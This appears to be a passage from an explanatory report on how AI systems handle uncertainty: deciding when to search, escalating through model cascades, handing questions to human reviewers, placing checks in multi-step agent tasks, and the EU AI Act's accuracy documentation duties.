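If the expense and delay of a search amount to 0.05 points, s must exceed p by 5 percentage points to justify searching when errors carry no penalty, but by only 0.5 percentage points when L = 9. A medical assistant should therefore search even when it is fairly sure, while a quiz assistant can often answer from memory.

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested how well commercial models decide when to search. The researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about widely known facts and 200 from news published in November 2025, which was, to their knowledge, after the models' training data ended. Every question included a "not enough information" option. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast searched for 90–92% of the news questions but only 2 of the 200 questions about widely known facts.

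Without search, GPT-5 mini got 37% of the news questions right and about 14% wrong, and it abstained on the rest. With search, it got 83% right and about 3% wrong. Mistral Small did far worse because it rarely searched. It correctly answered 38 of the 39 questions it searched for, but it did not search for 152 questions and abstained on 90 of those. A system like this may detect that it lacks an answer and still not search for it.

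The two successful models, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, relied partly on wording when deciding whether to search. More than half of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", but only one of the familiar questions did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model from −1 to 1. Models gained points for searches that led to the right answer and mostly lost points for failing to search. The two models scored 0.83–0.85 on questions with such cues and 0.57–0.58 on those without. "Who is the pope?" has no such cue, although its answer can change suddenly. A developer can require a search for questions about office-holders, prices and laws instead of leaving the decision to the model.

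The test compares whole products, and the prompts differed between companies. Some news questions were also guessable, since models that answered them without searching were right 69–79% of the time.

Agents can also search too much. *SAAS* (2026) describes agents that search for things they already know and keep searching after they have found enough evidence. To correct this, it compares a model's attempts with search on and off to identify where search is needed, then penalises unnecessary searches during training.

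### Documents as a source of new unknowns

A system that depends on documents is limited by what they cover. Suppose search finds the right document for 90 of 100 questions, and the model reads it correctly 95% of the time. For the other 10 questions, the model relies on memory and gets 2 right. On average, the system gives 87.5 correct answers and 12.5 wrong ones. If it abstained whenever it found no suitable document, it would lose 2 correct answers and avoid 8 wrong ones, reducing the error rate to 5% of the questions it answers.

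To do this, the system has to detect that the document is missing. A search of a company's own files can return nothing, which is a clear signal, but a web search nearly always returns something, and the news audits showed that those results may be unreliable. The software can check whether a passage supports the answer, but a false answer will pass this check if the passage contains the same error.

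Checking whether repeated answers agree also won't reveal that a document, such as a price list, is outdated, because the model reads the same version each time. Showing the user each document's date would be more informative.

### Passing the question to a stronger model

In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the software passes the question to a more expensive model if the cheap one's confidence is low. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades built from eight models on five benchmarks, with nine ways of measuring confidence. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same cost. Allowing more than two models brought no further improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points.

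The disappointing result for longer cascades comes from questions that are hard for every model. Such a question gives the first model low confidence, so the software passes it on, and the next model gets it wrong too. Bouchard derives a formula for this. For two models, the accuracy gained by escalating on low confidence rather than at random, averaged over all escalation rates, is

π₁(1 − π₁)(A₁ − ½) − π₂(1 − π₂)(A₂ − ½)

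Here π₁ and π₂ are the accuracies of the cheap and the expensive model. A₁ is the AUROC of the cheap model's confidence for predicting whether its own answer is right, and A₂ is the AUROC of the same confidence for predicting whether the expensive model's answer is right. Suppose π₁ is 60%, π₂ is 80% and A₁ is 0.8. If the confidence doesn't predict whether the expensive model will be right, A₂ is 0.5 and the gain is 7.2 points. If A₂ is 0.7 because both models tend to get the same questions wrong, the gain falls to 4.0 points.

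A better score for deciding when to escalate would predict how much the second model improves the answer. *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) argues for this because the second model can also be wrong. Bouchard's results support the idea. Scores trained to predict the improvement did at least as well as matching scores trained to predict the first model's correctness on four of the five benchmarks, and the two were practically tied on the fifth. The largest advantage was 2.7 points.

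For some questions, a search would help more than a larger model, because the answers lie outside the knowledge boundaries of small and large models alike. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested Gemma models with 1 and 12 billion parameters on questions about little-known subjects. In a small preliminary sample, both models were wrong on 72% of the questions.

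The confidence signal can also cost more than the escalation saves. If the software samples k answers from the small model to measure agreement, passes on a share r of the questions, and pays γ times as much for a large-model answer as for a small-model one, the cascade is cheaper than always using the large model only when

k + rγ < γ, or γ > k / (1 − r)

For the Gemma pair, the researchers took γ to be 12, the ratio of the models' sizes. On school maths problems, the cascade's best setting used 10 samples and sent 56% of the questions to the large model. It used 16.7 units of compute per question, against 12 for the large model alone. With five samples, the cascade used between 9.8 and 11.6 units and was more accurate than the large model.

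At the 56% escalation rate, 4.3% of escalations replaced a right answer with a wrong one, but the cascade still got 52.8% of the problems right, compared with 48.4% for the large model alone. The small model also benefited from a majority vote among its samples, so confidence was not the only reason for the improvement.

A developer who needs an error guarantee also has to check each model separately. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) notes that rules for passing questions from one model to the next do not by themselves test whether each stage stays within its share of the permitted errors. Suppose the first model answers 70% of questions with a 3% error rate, and the second answers the rest with a 12% error rate. The overall error rate is 5.7%, but a company that had tested only the first model would expect 3%.

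### Handing the question to a person

The system can hand a question to a person, who can phone a supplier, examine a patient or exercise judgment that the law reserves for people. The software sends the question to a queue with whatever the model found and the reason for doubt, and tells the user to expect a delay. The main drawback is the staff time this takes. If an insurer receives 4,000 questions a day and flags a quarter of them, its staff have 1,000 to handle. At six minutes each, these take 100 hours, the full working day of more than twelve people.

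If the insurer has only eight people, about 360 questions a day go unhandled. Releasing the model's answers to those questions anyway would lower the cut-off without anyone having decided to. It would be better to abstain on some and reserve the staff for the users who would be harmed most by getting no answer. The model's exact confidence matters little in choosing those users, because once the system withholds an answer, the user gets nothing unless a person steps in.

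The person also has to know more than the model. The experiments with users showed that people who don't know a subject judge answers little better than chance, so handing a medical question to a call-centre worker with no medical training would mainly add delay. Showing the reviewer the model's draft might also weaken the check, so an insurer could have staff reach their own answer before seeing the draft in the cases where an error would be most harmful.

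### Where an agent should stop to ask

An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as finding a supplier, comparing prices and placing an order. If a task has n steps, and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps at 98%,

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

A 95% cut-off for each step would let all of these steps through, yet a third of the tasks would fail. To succeed in 95% of tasks without any checks, each step would have to succeed 99.7% of the time.

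Steps in real tasks are not independent, which can raise or lower the overall success rate. If an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and its steps succeed 96% of the time on the other half, steps still succeed 98% of the time on average, but 72% of tasks succeed. Agents can also notice and correct some of their mistakes. But an early mistake can make every later step useless, even if the agent performs each one correctly.

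The software can estimate the chance that every step since the last check was correct by multiplying the confidence of each step. At 98% per step, the product is 90.4% after five steps and 88.6% after six, so an agent that has to stay above 90% should stop for a check after every fifth step. This works only if the confidence is well calibrated, because multiplying compounds a small bias in each step.

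Steps usually differ in risk, so a signal of the risk at each step is much more useful than a fixed schedule for asking for help. Suppose a task has 19 steps that each succeed 99.5% of the time and one that succeeds 70% of the time. The whole task succeeds about 64% of the time. If the agent asks for help at the difficult step from a person who always gets it right, the success rate rises to 91%. Asking at any other step would raise it by less than half a percentage point.

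An agent should also stop for a check before any step it can't undo. Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of getting each step of a 20-step task right, and the eleventh step sends a payment. Without an earlier check, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the first ten steps went wrong. A check after the last step might find that mistake, but only after the money was sent. When every step can be undone, a later check catches more mistakes but leaves the agent with more work to redo.

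Training can help an agent judge when to continue. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) estimates how reliable an agent's interim conclusion is before a search and how much the retrieved evidence improves it, then rewards the agent for searches that help. The method reportedly balanced accuracy and search effort better than other trained agents did on seven sets of questions. A wrong step in answering questions wastes effort, but an agent that can spend money needs a stricter rule. It also needs a list of its permitted tools outside the model, because the models that Yin, Sha and colleagues trained readily made up tools they didn't have.

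### Limits stated in documents

Developers can also describe a system's limits in writing, and European law will require some of them to. The EU AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, a category based on a system's purpose, so it includes a language model that ranks job applicants but not one that answers quiz questions. *Article 13* requires instructions that give the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page also calls for the instructions to include accuracy levels.

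These duties do not apply yet. According to National Law Review, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit. The *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers AI in products such as medical devices. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards as one reason for the changes.

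The instructions required by Article 13 are for deployers, the organisations that use the system, so a rejected job applicant may never see them. The instructions can help a hospital decide whether to buy a system, especially if they specify where accuracy drops, such as on questions about drugs approved after the training cutoff. They must also describe human oversight measures, including technical ones that help staff interpret the output. A signal for each answer could be one of those measures, but Article 13 doesn't specifically require it.

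A nurse can't tell from an overall accuracy figure whether to doubt a particular answer. The figure can also go out of date when the developer updates the model or when users begin asking about something new. A list of known weak areas is more helpful, but staff would have to remember it and recognise when a question falls into one of them. Software can do this more consistently.

A signal for each answer also needs documentation, so that the hospital can check which questions the developer tested the signal on and when.
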